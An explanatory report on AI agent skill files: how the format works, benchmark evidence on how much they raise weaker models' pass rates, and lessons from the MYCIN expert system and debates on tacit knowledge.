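# Written expert knowledge as a way to strengthen weaker AI agents: lessons from expert systems, and the question of offensive uplift

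## What a skill file is and how an agent uses it

A skill file is a text file of instructions for a class of tasks, which an AI agent reads while it works. People write skill files to supply know-how that the agent's training did not, such as which data source to use, what order to do things in, and what usually goes wrong. The idea of writing down expertise for a machine predates language models. From the 1970s to the 1990s, researchers and companies built expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from human experts to reach conclusions in a narrow field.

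An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness. The model, trained on very large amounts of text, takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, files and memory. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenHands are all harnesses. When the model's output contains a command, the harness runs it and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. The harness also loads skill files. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on 87 tasks with and without skill files, stresses that a skill file does nothing without a harness that can find it and add its contents to the model's input.

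### The format

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the current format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December so that other companies' harnesses could load the same files. The launch post, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), compares writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new hire. The comparison fits because a new hire is usually competent but doesn't yet know how things work locally. Jones's *Agent Skills* similarly points out that an agent may be able to perform a task but lack information about a team's process or what a good result looks like.

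Agent Skills' *Specification* defines a skill as a folder containing at least one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a short header that must give a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The description should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Instructions follow in any form, though the specification recommends numbered steps, examples of inputs and outputs, and common edge cases. The author may add scripts (code for the agent to run), references (longer documentation) and assets such as templates or lookup tables.

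One SkillsBench task shows what goes into such a file. The agent has to find out which of a set of American river gauges recorded flooding, and on how many days. To do this, it must combine water levels from the US Geological Survey with the flood thresholds that the National Weather Service sets for each river. The task comes with three skill files.

SkillsBench's *USGS Data Download Guide* names a software package for fetching USGS measurements and gives the code number for water height, as opposed to flow volume. It also notes that daily height figures are often unavailable, so the agent should fetch the readings that gauges record every 15 minutes and calculate daily figures from them.

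SkillsBench's *NWS Flood Thresholds Guide* covers the source of the thresholds. It gives the address of a table covering thousands of gauges and identifies which of four warning-level columns defines a flood. It also notes that the table has 43 column headings but 44 columns of data, so a program that reads it naively will fail, and that a value of -9999 means a gauge has no threshold.

Last, SkillsBench's *Flood Detection Guide* instructs the agent to count the days on which the highest reading equals or exceeds the threshold. A daily average could miss a short peak.

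Little of this is hydrology. A person typically learns about something like the extra column when a program crashes and they spend an hour finding the cause. Much of the value of a skill file comes from saving the next reader that hour.

### Loading in three stages

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is its context window, measured in tokens of roughly three quarters of an English word each. An agent with hundreds of skills cannot fit them all in this window, so under the Agent Skills format it loads them in stages called discovery, activation and execution.

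During discovery, the harness shows the model only the name and description of each installed skill, which take up about 100 tokens per skill. An agent with the flood task would see a skill named "flood-detection", perhaps among dozens of unrelated entries, with a description that mentions counting flood days. If the model picks that entry as relevant, activation begins. The agent opens SKILL.md, and the full instructions enter the context window. The specification recommends keeping these instructions below 5,000 tokens and 500 lines.

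During execution, the agent follows the instructions and opens other files only when it needs them. The flood guides put their code samples directly in the text, where the agent can copy and adapt them. Anthropic's example skill for handling PDF documents makes more use of the folder. Its instructions for filling in forms are in a separate file, which the agent can leave unopened if the task doesn't involve a form. The folder also includes a script that extracts form fields without loading the script or the PDF into the context window.

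If a skill file's description is vague, the agent may never open the file, however good the contents. Even a relevant description does not guarantee that the agent will open it, because a language model makes the choice. *GitSkills* (2026), a dataset of skill files from the code-hosting site GitHub, points out that the model selects skills probabilistically and that no compiler checks the selection.

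On the flood task, Li and colleagues report an average pass rate of 1.9% without skill files and 68.5% with them, across 18 combinations of model and harness. The lift is the pass rate with a skill file minus the pass rate without it, for the same agent on the same tasks, which here is about 67 percentage points. Normalized gain divides the lift by the room for improvement left without the file. That room was 98.1 points, so the normalized gain is about 68%. A weaker agent is one whose model, without help, scores clearly lower than the best available models on the same tasks. Both measures are useful for such an agent because they show how much of its shortfall a file makes up.

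The flood result is a favourable case, though. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) object in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* that the three files together come close to a step-by-step solution of this one task. Li and colleagues require that skill files carry expertise for a class of problems and reject files that leak answers. Both descriptions seem fair, because the files would work for any set of American river gauges but for almost nothing else. It is also not quite clear which knowledge produced the result. Li and colleagues credit the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, a statistical method for estimating how often floods recur, but the three files contain only the simpler comparison of daily peaks with thresholds.

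### A rule from an expert system

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections, is among the best documented of the older systems. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds the rules and facts about the subject. The inference engine is the separate program that reasons with them. One of MYCIN's rules, which van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, prints in both English and program code, runs in substance as follows:

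> IF the organism is gram-negative (by a laboratory staining test), and it is rod-shaped, and it grows without oxygen,
> THEN there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, on a scale from -1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). MYCIN grew to about 500 such rules. To identify an organism, the inference engine collected every rule with a conclusion about identity and tested each rule's conditions. If a condition depended on a missing fact, the engine searched for other rules that could establish it, and if that failed, it prompted the physician for the information. If the physician could not answer, the engine ignored the rule.

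An infectious disease expert usually stated a piece of medical knowledge in English, and a programmer converted it into a rule in code. This is one form of elicitation, which means getting an expert's knowledge into explicit form by interview, observation, testing or analysis of results. Because the knowledge base was separate from the inference engine, the team could add or change a rule without rewriting the rest of the program. The separation also made it easy for a physician to question the system by typing WHY, which displayed the rule that the engine was trying to apply.

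A skill file resembles a MYCIN rule in that it is a modular piece of know-how, separate from the machinery that uses it, and its description does roughly the job of the rule's IF part. The main difference is that MYCIN's engine executes a rule literally, as code, while a language model interprets a skill file as text, using its existing knowledge of rivers, tables and programming. The engine checks whether the stored value for the stain matches the value in the rule, but it has no other information about what a stain is.

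The surplus column in the flood table shows why this is useful. The threshold guide contains a line of code that cuts every row to 43 fields, next to a plain-English instruction to truncate the data rows to match the number of headings. If the Weather Service adds a column and its heading, the code will be wrong but the instruction will still be correct. A program that has only the code will break, while a language model that reads both has a fair chance of using the instruction to correct the number.

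Expert systems were prone to brittleness, meaning that they failed abruptly, often without warning, when a case fell outside their written knowledge. It is harder to say whether a model's ability to interpret instructions prevents such failures or only replaces them with others. A model that can repair an instruction can also misread or drop it. Li and colleagues observed that in some harnesses the agent acknowledged the contents of a skill file and then did not use them, whereas MYCIN's engine could not ignore a rule that applied. The contrast is not absolute, though, because any script in a skill folder runs as literally as a MYCIN rule.

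### Prompts, retrieval, tools and fine-tuning

There are several other ways to give a model what it lacks, and the flood task shows how they differ. A prompt is the text a user types for the occasion, such as "count the flood days, and use daily peaks." The next user has to think of it again. Document retrieval searches a collection for passages related to the request and adds them to the context. It might find the Weather Service's definition of flood stage, but a definition does not explain how to do the task. A tool is something the agent can call, such as the Survey's data interface, which returns water levels but no advice on what to do with them. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the task, which stores the know-how in the model's numerical parameters. It is expensive to repeat for every field, and a user cannot correct the result in a text editor.

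Li and colleagues place skill files among these by a combination of properties: they are reusable, give procedural guidance, can include executable code, and can move from one model to another. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), defines skills more strictly. A skill must have a condition for when it applies, a policy for what to do, a condition for stopping, and an interface through which an agent can call it, so a reusable piece of prompt text alone does not qualify. In practice, skills differ little from prompts. Once an agent has opened SKILL.md, the model receives its contents as text, much as it would a long prompt. The difference is that somebody wrote the text in advance for a class of tasks, and the agent can find it without the user's help.

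### Public libraries

A skill library is a collection of skill files from which an agent or its user can choose. The files are easy to write and copy, and their number has grown quickly. Li and colleagues counted 2,014,000 skills in public sources in spring 2026, compared with about 37,000 in a count that January. They removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, so the number of distinct files is probably lower. Other counts differ with the method. *@skills* (2026) found 56,804 skill folders in a July crawl of 1,133 code repositories, which included official collections from companies such as Amazon Web Services and Google. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), which announced the transfer of the standard to an industry body in October, reports 1 million published skills, nearly 280 million installations and support from more than 70 agent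 platforms.

The typical skill file is short. Li and colleagues report a median of about 1,200 tokens for SKILL.md, or roughly two printed pages, and SKILL.md was the only file in about 60% of the folders they could examine. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) reports that nine in ten software engineering skills have at most 4,150 tokens. Their average is 2,078 tokens, raised by a small number of very long files.

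*What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) examined about 138,000 public skill files and found mostly routine help with software development, such as debugging and documentation, so the two million public files should not be taken as two million pieces of expert knowledge. At least 14.4% of the files examined were explicitly marked as AI-generated, and the true share is likely higher because many generated files have no such mark. Li and colleagues scored the public stock for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples. The mean was 6.2 points out of 12, compared with 10.1 for the skills in their own benchmark.

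### What can be written, and for whom

Some expertise may never make it into a skill file, however good the file is. Tacit knowledge is know-how that a person uses but has not put, or cannot put, into words. A hydrologist who glances at a water-level record and distrusts the sensor may be unable to explain what looked wrong.

Anyone with a copy of a skill file has access to the knowledge written in it, and some of the tasks such files can cover are harmful. A playbook is one or more skill files that lay out a whole working method, such as how to audit a program's security or how to attack it. Offensive uplift is how much a given aid increases someone's ability to cause harm, compared with what they could do without it. One question is how far written expert knowledge can bring a weaker agent towards a stronger one, given what expert systems revealed about elicitation, brittleness and upkeep.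 The other is whether the same knowledge gives offensive uplift to people who could not otherwise do the damage.

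## How much a weaker agent gains from a skill file

Li and colleagues found that skill files raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% over all 87 tasks and 18 agents, and some agents gained six times as much as others. The gain of about 67 points on the flood task is four times the average.

### How SkillsBench measures the gain

Each task in SkillsBench contains a written assignment, the data, a folder of skill files, a reference solution and a program that checks the result. The tasks come from eight domains, including natural science, finance, office work and software engineering. Most are long. By the benchmark's estimates, a human specialist without AI would need one to four hours for 53 of them and more than four hours for 28.

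Each agent attempted every task three times with the skill folder and three times without it, always in a fresh copy of the same environment. Fifteen models ran in OpenHands, and three of them also ran in their own developer's harness, for a total of 18 agents and 9,396 runs. Fixed tests grade the output without a human or model judge, for example by checking whether a number falls within a tolerance. A run passes only if it satisfies every test.

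Li and colleagues enforce their ban on leaked answers in three ways. The assignment never mentions the files, so the agent has to find them itself. An automated audit rejects any file that contains the task's file names, its expected outputs or the exact commands that solve it. Contributors also had to use existing expertise, so they drew the files from public collections or their own earlier work.

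With pass rates in percent, the formulas for lift and normalized gain are:

> lift = pass rate with files − pass rate without files
>
> normalized gain = lift ÷ (100 − pass rate without files)

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, passed 26.9% of its runs without skill files and 50.1% with them. This 23.2-point gain cut its failure rate by just under 32% (23.2 ÷ 73.1), a measure called normalized gain.

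All 18 agents improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The mean gain was 16.6 points, and the mean normalized gain was 25.5%. The gain also varied by field, from 28.8 points in natural science to 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute this to models having been trained on much more software than, say, scientific signal processing.

Ten of the 87 tasks account for almost half of the overall gain. Their scores rose by an average of 67 points, while the other 77 gained about 10. One of the ten asks for an analysis of hedge funds' holdings from their regulatory filings. No agent completed it without a skill file, but 68.5% of runs passed with one that explains where the filings are and how they are laid out. A file can turn failure into success when an agent lacks one specific procedure, but it helps much less when the task is hard for other reasons.

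### Whether a file multiplies ability

It is tempting to call a skill file a multiplier. Taken literally, this would mean that a file scales every agent's pass rate by the same factor. The results for eight of the models in OpenHands show how far that is from the case:

| Model | Without files (%) | With files (%) | Lift (points) | Normalized gain (%) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 | 32.6 | 1.31 |
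| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7 | 54.1 | 8.4 | 15.5 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 48.2 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 1.17 |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7 | 58.4 | 25.7 | 38.1 | 1.79 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 29.9 | 41.4 | 11.5 | 16.4 | 1.38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.9 | 50.1 | 23.2 | 31.8 | 1.86 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1 | 34.9 | 16.8 | 20.5 | 1.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0 | 20.1 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 1.26 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro with files (50.1%) scores about the same as GPT-5.5 without them (51.5%). Each figure comes from 261 runs and has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the two are indistinguishable. When people say that a file turns a weak model into a strong one, they have this kind of comparison in mind, in which only the weaker model has the files. When both models have them, GPT-5.5 scores 67.3%, and the gap between the two is 17.2 points, down 30% from 24.6 points when neither has them.

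The size of that reduction follows from the normalized gains, which happen to be nearly equal for these two models. If skill files remove the same share of both agents' failures, they shrink the gap between the agents by that share, but the weaker agent still fails more often.

The comparison with an unaided GPT-5.5 matters less to someone who can afford the stronger model, because they will give it the files too. For someone who can't afford it, or who has to run thousands of tasks, a weaker model with files may be a good substitute. In the same harness, GPT-5.4 Mini with files passed 41.4% of runs at an average cost of $0.30, while Claude Opus 4.7 without files passed 42.1% at $10.99.

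Agents in the middle of the range gained most. Of the fifteen models tested in OpenHands, the four that passed more than 40% of runs without skill files gained 10.6 points on average, and the eight that passed between 26% and 34% gained 19.3. The three weakest gained 13.2 on average, but their gains varied widely. Grok 4.3 and MiniMax M2.7 gained 18.8 and 16.8 points, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the smallest of Google's models in the test, gained only 4.1. Giving skill files to both Flash Lite and GPT-5.5 widened the gap between them from 35.5 points to 47.2.

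### What an agent needs in order to use a file

Flash Lite opened one of the task's skill files in only 46.4% of its runs, the lowest rate of the 18 agents. That explains part of its poor result, though probably not most of it, because it passed only 29.8% of the runs in which it did open a file. Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the same harness, opened files only slightly more often, in 54.0% of runs, but passed 68.7% of those. An agent therefore needs at least to notice that a file is relevant and to follow its instructions over many steps.

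Neither ability follows directly from how well the agent does without a skill file. MiniMax M2.7 started only two points above Flash Lite but gained four times as much from skill files. The harness also matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 60.8% overall in Google's own Gemini CLI, where it opened skill files in 90.4% of runs, compared with a 52.8% pass rate in OpenHands.

*Agent Skill Framework* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of small models in industrial use, measured the two abilities separately. It tested models of 270 million to 80 billion parameters (the usual measure of a model's size) on three sorting tasks: judging film reviews as positive or negative, assigning financial text to one of 139 tags, and deciding from real insurance correspondence whether to pursue or close a claim. For each task, the researchers put the right skill file among four or five irrelevant ones.

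The smallest model picked the right file at most 19% of the time, which is no better than guessing. On the financial task, a model with 4 billion parameters picked the right file every time but barely benefited from it, with accuracy rising from 21.6% to 21.9%. Larger models benefited much more on the same task, with accuracy rising from 18.4% to 56.4% at 30 billion parameters and from 19.8% to 65.4% at 80 billion.

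The results on insurance claims were less encouraging. Without a file, nearly every model scored about 50%, the score a model gets by returning the same verdict on every claim. The file raised the 12-billion-parameter model to 57.5% but lowered the 30-billion one to 45.0%. The best result, 66.0%, came from an 80-billion-parameter model specialised for code. Xu and colleagues conclude that models of roughly 12 to 30 billion parameters benefit substantially, which fits the results on financial tags considerably better than those on insurance claims.

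A skill file seems to be of little use to an agent below some minimum ability. That minimum depends on the task, and no particular parameter count or unaided pass rate marks it reliably. It is also hard to locate from single results. For example, Flash Lite's lift of 4.1 points is within the margin of error, so the true lift could be zero or twice as large.

### The rerun with newer models

Vals AI (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, reran the benchmark of Li and colleagues on a newer set of models, again with three runs per task in each condition. Its ranking of agents with skill files had 36 entries on 19 November 2026. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked first with 69.8% at 9 cents per task, and Claude Fable 5.1 ranked sixth with 61.6% at $4.52 per task.

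DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is cheap, but it isn't a weaker agent on these tasks. It passed 61.7% of runs without skill files, which would have placed it fifth in a ranking where all its competitors had them. The files added about 8 points, half the average lift in the original study, so they deserve only part of the credit for its beating a model that costs fifty times as much.

In the same ranking, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without skill files scored 11 points higher than its predecessor, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, did with them. Anyone who had written skill files to make up for the older model's weaknesses would have gained more by waiting for the new model, although they could then have used the files with that model too.

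Vals AI shows the lift for only ten of its entries, and the range of 17.6 to 25.4 points suggests that these are the ten largest lifts. Two of them complicate the pattern in the original table by showing that both strong and weak agents can gain a lot. Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 21.0 points from a starting level of about 45%, and Qwen 3.8 27B, an Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters, gained 19.0 points from about 19%.

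Several models appear in both studies, so the rerun also tests how stable the numbers are. Some results agree well, such as MiniMax M3's gain of 23.3 points in the first study and 25.4 in the second. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 13.6 points in one study and 21.2 in the other, and GPT-5.5's score with files in OpenHands fell from 67.3% to 62.2%. Given this variation, a difference of a few points between two agents' gains probably means nothing.

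### Files written from another model's experience

The SkillsBench files come from human contributors. Files made from another model's work on many tasks can also help a weaker agent.

*SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this with successful runs by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. A language model first rewrote each run as a short program. It then cut the programs into pieces that each achieve one subgoal, grouped the pieces that follow the same logic, and turned each group into a function that other agents can call. For example, an agent finds a book in one run after searching two drawers, a desk and a bed, and finds a mug in another after searching two shelves and two drawers. Both runs follow the same routine: go to the next place, open it if it opens, look for the object, and repeat until the agent finds it.

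On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, these functions raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 54.5% to 98.5%, above the 96.3% that GPT-4o scored without them. GPT-4o rose only to 99.3% with them, so the gap between the two models shrank from 41.8 percentage points to 0.8. Guo and colleagues report Qwen3.5-9B's improvement as 80.8%, which is relative to its starting score. The absolute gain is 44 percentage points.

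On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, the same method raised Qwen3.5-9B's score only from 21.2% to 23.9%. GPT-4o gained more, from 23.9% to 29.1%, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did not improve.

The difference probably depends on how much of the work the code can take over. ALFWorld needed just five functions. When GPT-4o used them, each call replaced between five and six elementary actions on average, and as many as 33. No call failed. The weaker model only has to choose the function and name the object, and the program does the searching, as literally as MYCIN's engine applied a rule. On WebArena, a call replaced about three actions, and more than a fifth of calls ended in an error. GPT-4o also had less than 4 points left to gain on ALFWorld, so the gap was almost bound to shrink.

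Written instructions leave more of the work to the model, and in the results for these, stronger models gain more. In *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026), each of five models developed its own files for five benchmarks. The system ran training tasks, collected notes on what went wrong, proposed a change to one file, and kept the change only if it raised the score on a separate set of tasks. Three models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, gained 12.3, 17.5 and 23.9 points. The 9-billion-parameter model with files (47.4%) beat the 27-billion-parameter model without them (39.4%), but when both had files, the larger model's lead grew from 9.5 points to 15.9.

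The larger model might have gained more because it wrote better files or because it followed them better. Tang and colleagues separated these explanations by giving the same files to different models. On a spreadsheet benchmark, the file written by the 27-billion-parameter model raised the three models' scores from 14.6% to 33.0%, from 24.3% to 50.5%, and from 40.8% to 81.7%. The file roughly doubled every score, so the word "multiplier" is accurate here. Doubling also widened the gap between the smallest model and the largest from 26 points to 49.

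On a mathematics benchmark, the 27-billion-parameter model's file added 28 to 31 points to each of the three models' scores, so the weaker models gained about as much as the strongest. On questions about long office documents, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote a file that slightly lowered its own score but raised the 27-billion-parameter model's from 42.1% to 52.9%. The smaller model had written a good procedure but couldn't follow it. In its run logs, it lost track of the instructions amid the long documents and went back to its usual way of reading.

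The strongest model does not always write the best files. Gemma-4-31B, a Google model, reached 73.1% on the mathematics benchmark with the 4-billion model's file and only 61.8% with one from the much stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, also found that runs by weaker models produced more useful files for others than runs by stronger ones. A mixture of runs from several models did best, scoring 73.1% on test tasks, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for any single source. Belikova and colleagues suggest that imperfect runs contain more to learn from, which fits the note about the extra column in the flood table.

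Skill files written by weak models can also hurt performance. On the spreadsheet benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter model's file cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 50.5% to 18.1%. The file had accumulated workarounds for the smaller model's limitations, such as keeping every command to a single line. These workarounds stopped Gemini from writing complete programs, and the extra diagnostic steps could use up its allowed actions before it finished.

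### Length and number

Li and colleagues sorted their tasks by the length of the accompanying skill files. The quarter of tasks with the shortest files gained 19.0 points and the next quarter gained 21.5. The 38 tasks after that gained 14.5, and the five with the longest files gained 0.7. When grouped by number of files, tasks with one file gained 18.0 points, those with two or three gained 19.0, and those with four or more gained 10.1. Li and colleagues infer that exhaustive documentation gives an agent more to process and sometimes contradicts itself, and advise authors to write short files about one procedure.

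The advice is sensible, but these figures are weaker evidence for it than they look. The result for exhaustive files comes from only five tasks. More importantly, the comparison is between different tasks, and documentation may help less on the tasks that need long documentation.

A better test is to shorten a file and keep the task the same. Xu and Wu (2026) did this on 40 of the SkillsBench tasks in *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged*. GPT-5.4 Mini passed 26.7% of runs without files and 42.5% with the original files. When a program shortened the files by about a fifth, deleting some sentences and leaving the rest unchanged, the pass rate was 44.2%, no detectable change. When a language model rewrote the files more briefly, the rate fell to 37.5% for plain text and 29.2% for text under structured headings, hardly better than having no file. Rewriting probably loses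 small details that matter during the task, but the drop could be chance, since it was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Shortening the skill file also did not save money, because the file is a small part of what an agent reads and providers charge less for text that repeats from one step to the next. The choice of model had a far larger effect. GPT-5.5 with the original files passed 64.2%, at six and a half times the cost.

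So shortening a good file does not in itself improve it. The evidence that irrelevant files do harm is firmer. In one condition, Xu and colleagues put the right skill file and all the irrelevant ones into the model's context together. On the financial tags, the 80-billion-parameter model scored 19.6%, about the same as with no files at all. It scored 65.4% when it could choose one file and read only that, though the right file was available in both cases. A single file that covers every eventuality may do much the same harm.

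### How closely benchmark files fit their tasks

Liu and colleagues object that the flood files fit their task too closely, and this objection applies to the estimates as a whole. Files someone has matched to a task by hand should help more than files an agent happens to have installed.

The way Li and colleagues built the benchmark supports the objection. They took files from the top quarter by quality and rejected candidate tasks on which the files made no measurable difference. This is reasonable for comparing agents, but it inflates the average gain. They describe the benchmark as "an optimistic scenario".

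In the ten tasks with the largest gains, Li and colleagues found that the skill files often stated the exact format that the checking program inspects or the property that it tests. Real work also has requirements like these, such as the layout a regulator demands, but the author of a general file cannot know which ones will determine whether the next task succeeds.

The comparison also had no control condition in which agents received irrelevant text of the same length, so the gain could have come from the extra text itself. This is unlikely, because files the agents wrote for themselves lowered their pass rates.

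Belikova and colleagues tested skill files that fit their tasks more loosely. They wrote 22 general files, on subjects such as spreadsheets, databases and software testing, and used them across 382 workplace tasks. The average gain across 13 models was 2.8 points, even though they counted the better of two versions of the files for each model. This probably understates the gain for agents in normal use, because each model had one attempt and no tools, so it could not run a script or correct a mistake. A decent file probably adds between 2.8 and 16.6 points on an ordinary task, but these studies do not allow a more precise estimate.

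This problem affects the comparison between agents less, since all of them received the same files for the same tasks. It still has some effect, because the closer a file comes to solving a task, the less ability an agent needs to finish it, which favours weaker agents. With Belikova and colleagues' general files, Gemma 4 E4B, one of the smallest models in the study, gained 4.6 points and GPT-5.4 gained 2.5, narrowing the gap between them from 28.2 points to 26.1.

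## How much expertise can be put into words

Each of those files held know-how that a person or a model had been able to put into words. Long before language models, people disagreed about how much of an expert's ability remains after the expert has explained all they can, and expert systems made this a practical question.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, called knowledge that people cannot put into words tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from skills such as cycling and swimming. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but cannot say how they do it. Polanyi argues that people know some things only by relying on them while attending to something else, as a reader relies on the letters of a word while attending to its meaning. Anyone who concentrates wholly on such a detail loses the meaning it had. If so, an interviewer who asks an expert for the cues behind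 a judgement is asking them to attend to details they normally only rely on. Polanyi summarised the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* as "we can know more than we can tell", which does not specify how much more.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who worked in operations research, thought that most of what matters in expertise cannot be put into words. In their account, a learner passes through five stages, and explicit rules belong to the first. An instructor picks out features that a beginner can recognise without experience and supplies rules for acting on them, which the beginner follows "just like a computer following a program" (Dreyfus, *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*). An expert responds to the whole situation at once and, if there is time, deliberates to improve the intuition. *From Socrates to Expert Systems* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1986) concludes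 that expert systems are limited because their builders misunderstood what expertise is. The brothers also argued that no rule-based system could capture a physician's expertise.

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, drew the opposite lesson from building such systems. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he argues that a program's power on hard problems comes mainly from specialist knowledge and much less from its method of reasoning. The task is then to acquire that knowledge from experts, represent it and put it to use. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* credits Feigenbaum with naming this work "knowledge engineering". He could point to programs that already performed at expert level in parts of science and medicine.

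These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Feigenbaum's claim is about what a program can achieve, while much of the Dreyfus brothers' argument is about how experts think. They could both be right if a program could match an expert's answers by following rules that don't describe how any expert thinks. But the brothers also expected the program's answers to be worse than an expert's, which an experiment can test.

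The sociologist Harry Collins later argued that the term "tacit" covers several different obstacles. Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, distinguishes three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. It stays unsaid because nobody asked, or because the speaker assumed that the listener knew. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, points out that it also includes secrets.
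- Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a community. Riding the same bicycle through city traffic requires it, because the rider has to judge what local drivers will expect.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins calls relational tacit knowledge the key to telling the other kinds apart. The category also makes the subject less mysterious. Collins complains, in a passage quoted in Kiesling's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, that Polanyi made tacit knowledge seem stranger than it is. The hydrologist who distrusts a sensor at a glance may need only an afternoon with old records to work out that faulty sensors produce suspiciously flat lines, though nobody could have known in advance that this would take an afternoon's work rather than a lifetime's experience.

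### How MYCIN's rules worked together

MYCIN is a good test of these views because its developers published its rules, its arithmetic and its results. One rule, for patients with meningitis (an infection of the membranes around the brain), reads in substance:

> IF the infection is meningitis, and only circumstantial evidence is available, and the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is receiving corticosteroids,
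> THEN the organism might be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

"Circumstantial" here means that the laboratory has not yet identified the organism. Corticosteroids are drugs that weaken the body's defences.

To test the last condition, the program finds a rule that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids. Under another rule, a patient who is not a "compromised host" is definitely not immunosuppressed. No rule determines whether the patient is a compromised host, so the program asks the physician. In the consultation reproduced in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983), the physician answers no. The program then concludes from the two rules that the patient has not received corticosteroids, so the meningitis rule fails and the program does not need to ask about the drugs.

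The chain removes the need for one question, but it is safe only because physicians count corticosteroid treatment among the things that compromise a host. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, an account by MYCIN's developers, acknowledges a similar dependence in a question about whether an earlier dose of a drug was "adequate". The rules work only if the user and the rule's author mean the same thing by the word. Part of the expertise behind MYCIN's answers therefore came from the user.

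### How certainty factors combine

MYCIN multiplies a rule's certainty factor by the certainty of its weakest condition. The corticosteroid rule supports *E. coli* at 0.4 if all four conditions are certain, but at only 0.2 if the certainty that the meningitis is bacterial drops to 0.5. MYCIN generally treats a condition as met only if its certainty is above 0.2, to avoid pursuing very weak evidence.

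Several rules may point to the same organism. For two positive factors X and Y, the combined factor is:

> X + Y × (1 − X)

Suppose the patient is also an adult alcoholic. Another of MYCIN's rules then supports *E. coli* at 0.2. This adds a fifth of the 0.6 remaining between 0.4 and certainty, so the total becomes 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. The total is the same whichever rule is applied first.

If one factor is positive and the other negative, the formula is:

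> (X + Y) ÷ (1 − the smaller of the two, ignoring signs)

Evidence against *E. coli* at −0.3 would lower its score from 0.52 to 0.22 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.31. Until about 1977, the program subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it, which gave odd results. Eight or nine rules in favour could bring a conclusion to 0.999, and one rule against it at 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, just below the threshold. Under the new formula, the same conclusion stays above 0.99.

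*The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia article, describes this scheme as the standard approach to uncertainty in rule-based systems. Yet a certainty factor is hard to interpret because it combines how likely an organism is with how dangerous it would be to miss, and sometimes with the author's doubts about the rule. The rule for burn patients gives *Pseudomonas* extra weight because the infection is often fatal and resists common antibiotics, but a reader sees only the number.

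Members of the project argued about the numbers. Victor Yu, the physician who wrote the meningitis rules, gave many clues factors as low as 0.05 or 0.1, so that several together would cross the threshold. William Clancey, then a student on the project, objected in a 1976 email. He wrote, in effect, that an expert who saw six such findings side by side might think the combination made no sense and want to know why somebody had prescribed corticosteroids in the first place. Yu replied that he had separated the clues because he believed they were independent. Clancey's worry is close to that of the Dreyfus brothers, that a program adding up findings misses how an expert sees the patient as a whole.

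The exact numbers mattered little in practice. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded the factors to coarser scales and reran ten meningitis cases. When they allowed only multiples of 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the treatment in none. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. An expert whose rules name the right associations can apparently be vague about their strength. The treatment changed less often than the list because one antibiotic works against many organisms. Rounding would have mattered more in a program that had to name the single most likely organism.

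### The blinded evaluation

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested whether the rules produced good treatment. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. Nine prescribers each recommended treatment from the same written summaries: MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The treatment each patient had actually received made a tenth set. The human prescribers could consult any reference work and had no time limit.

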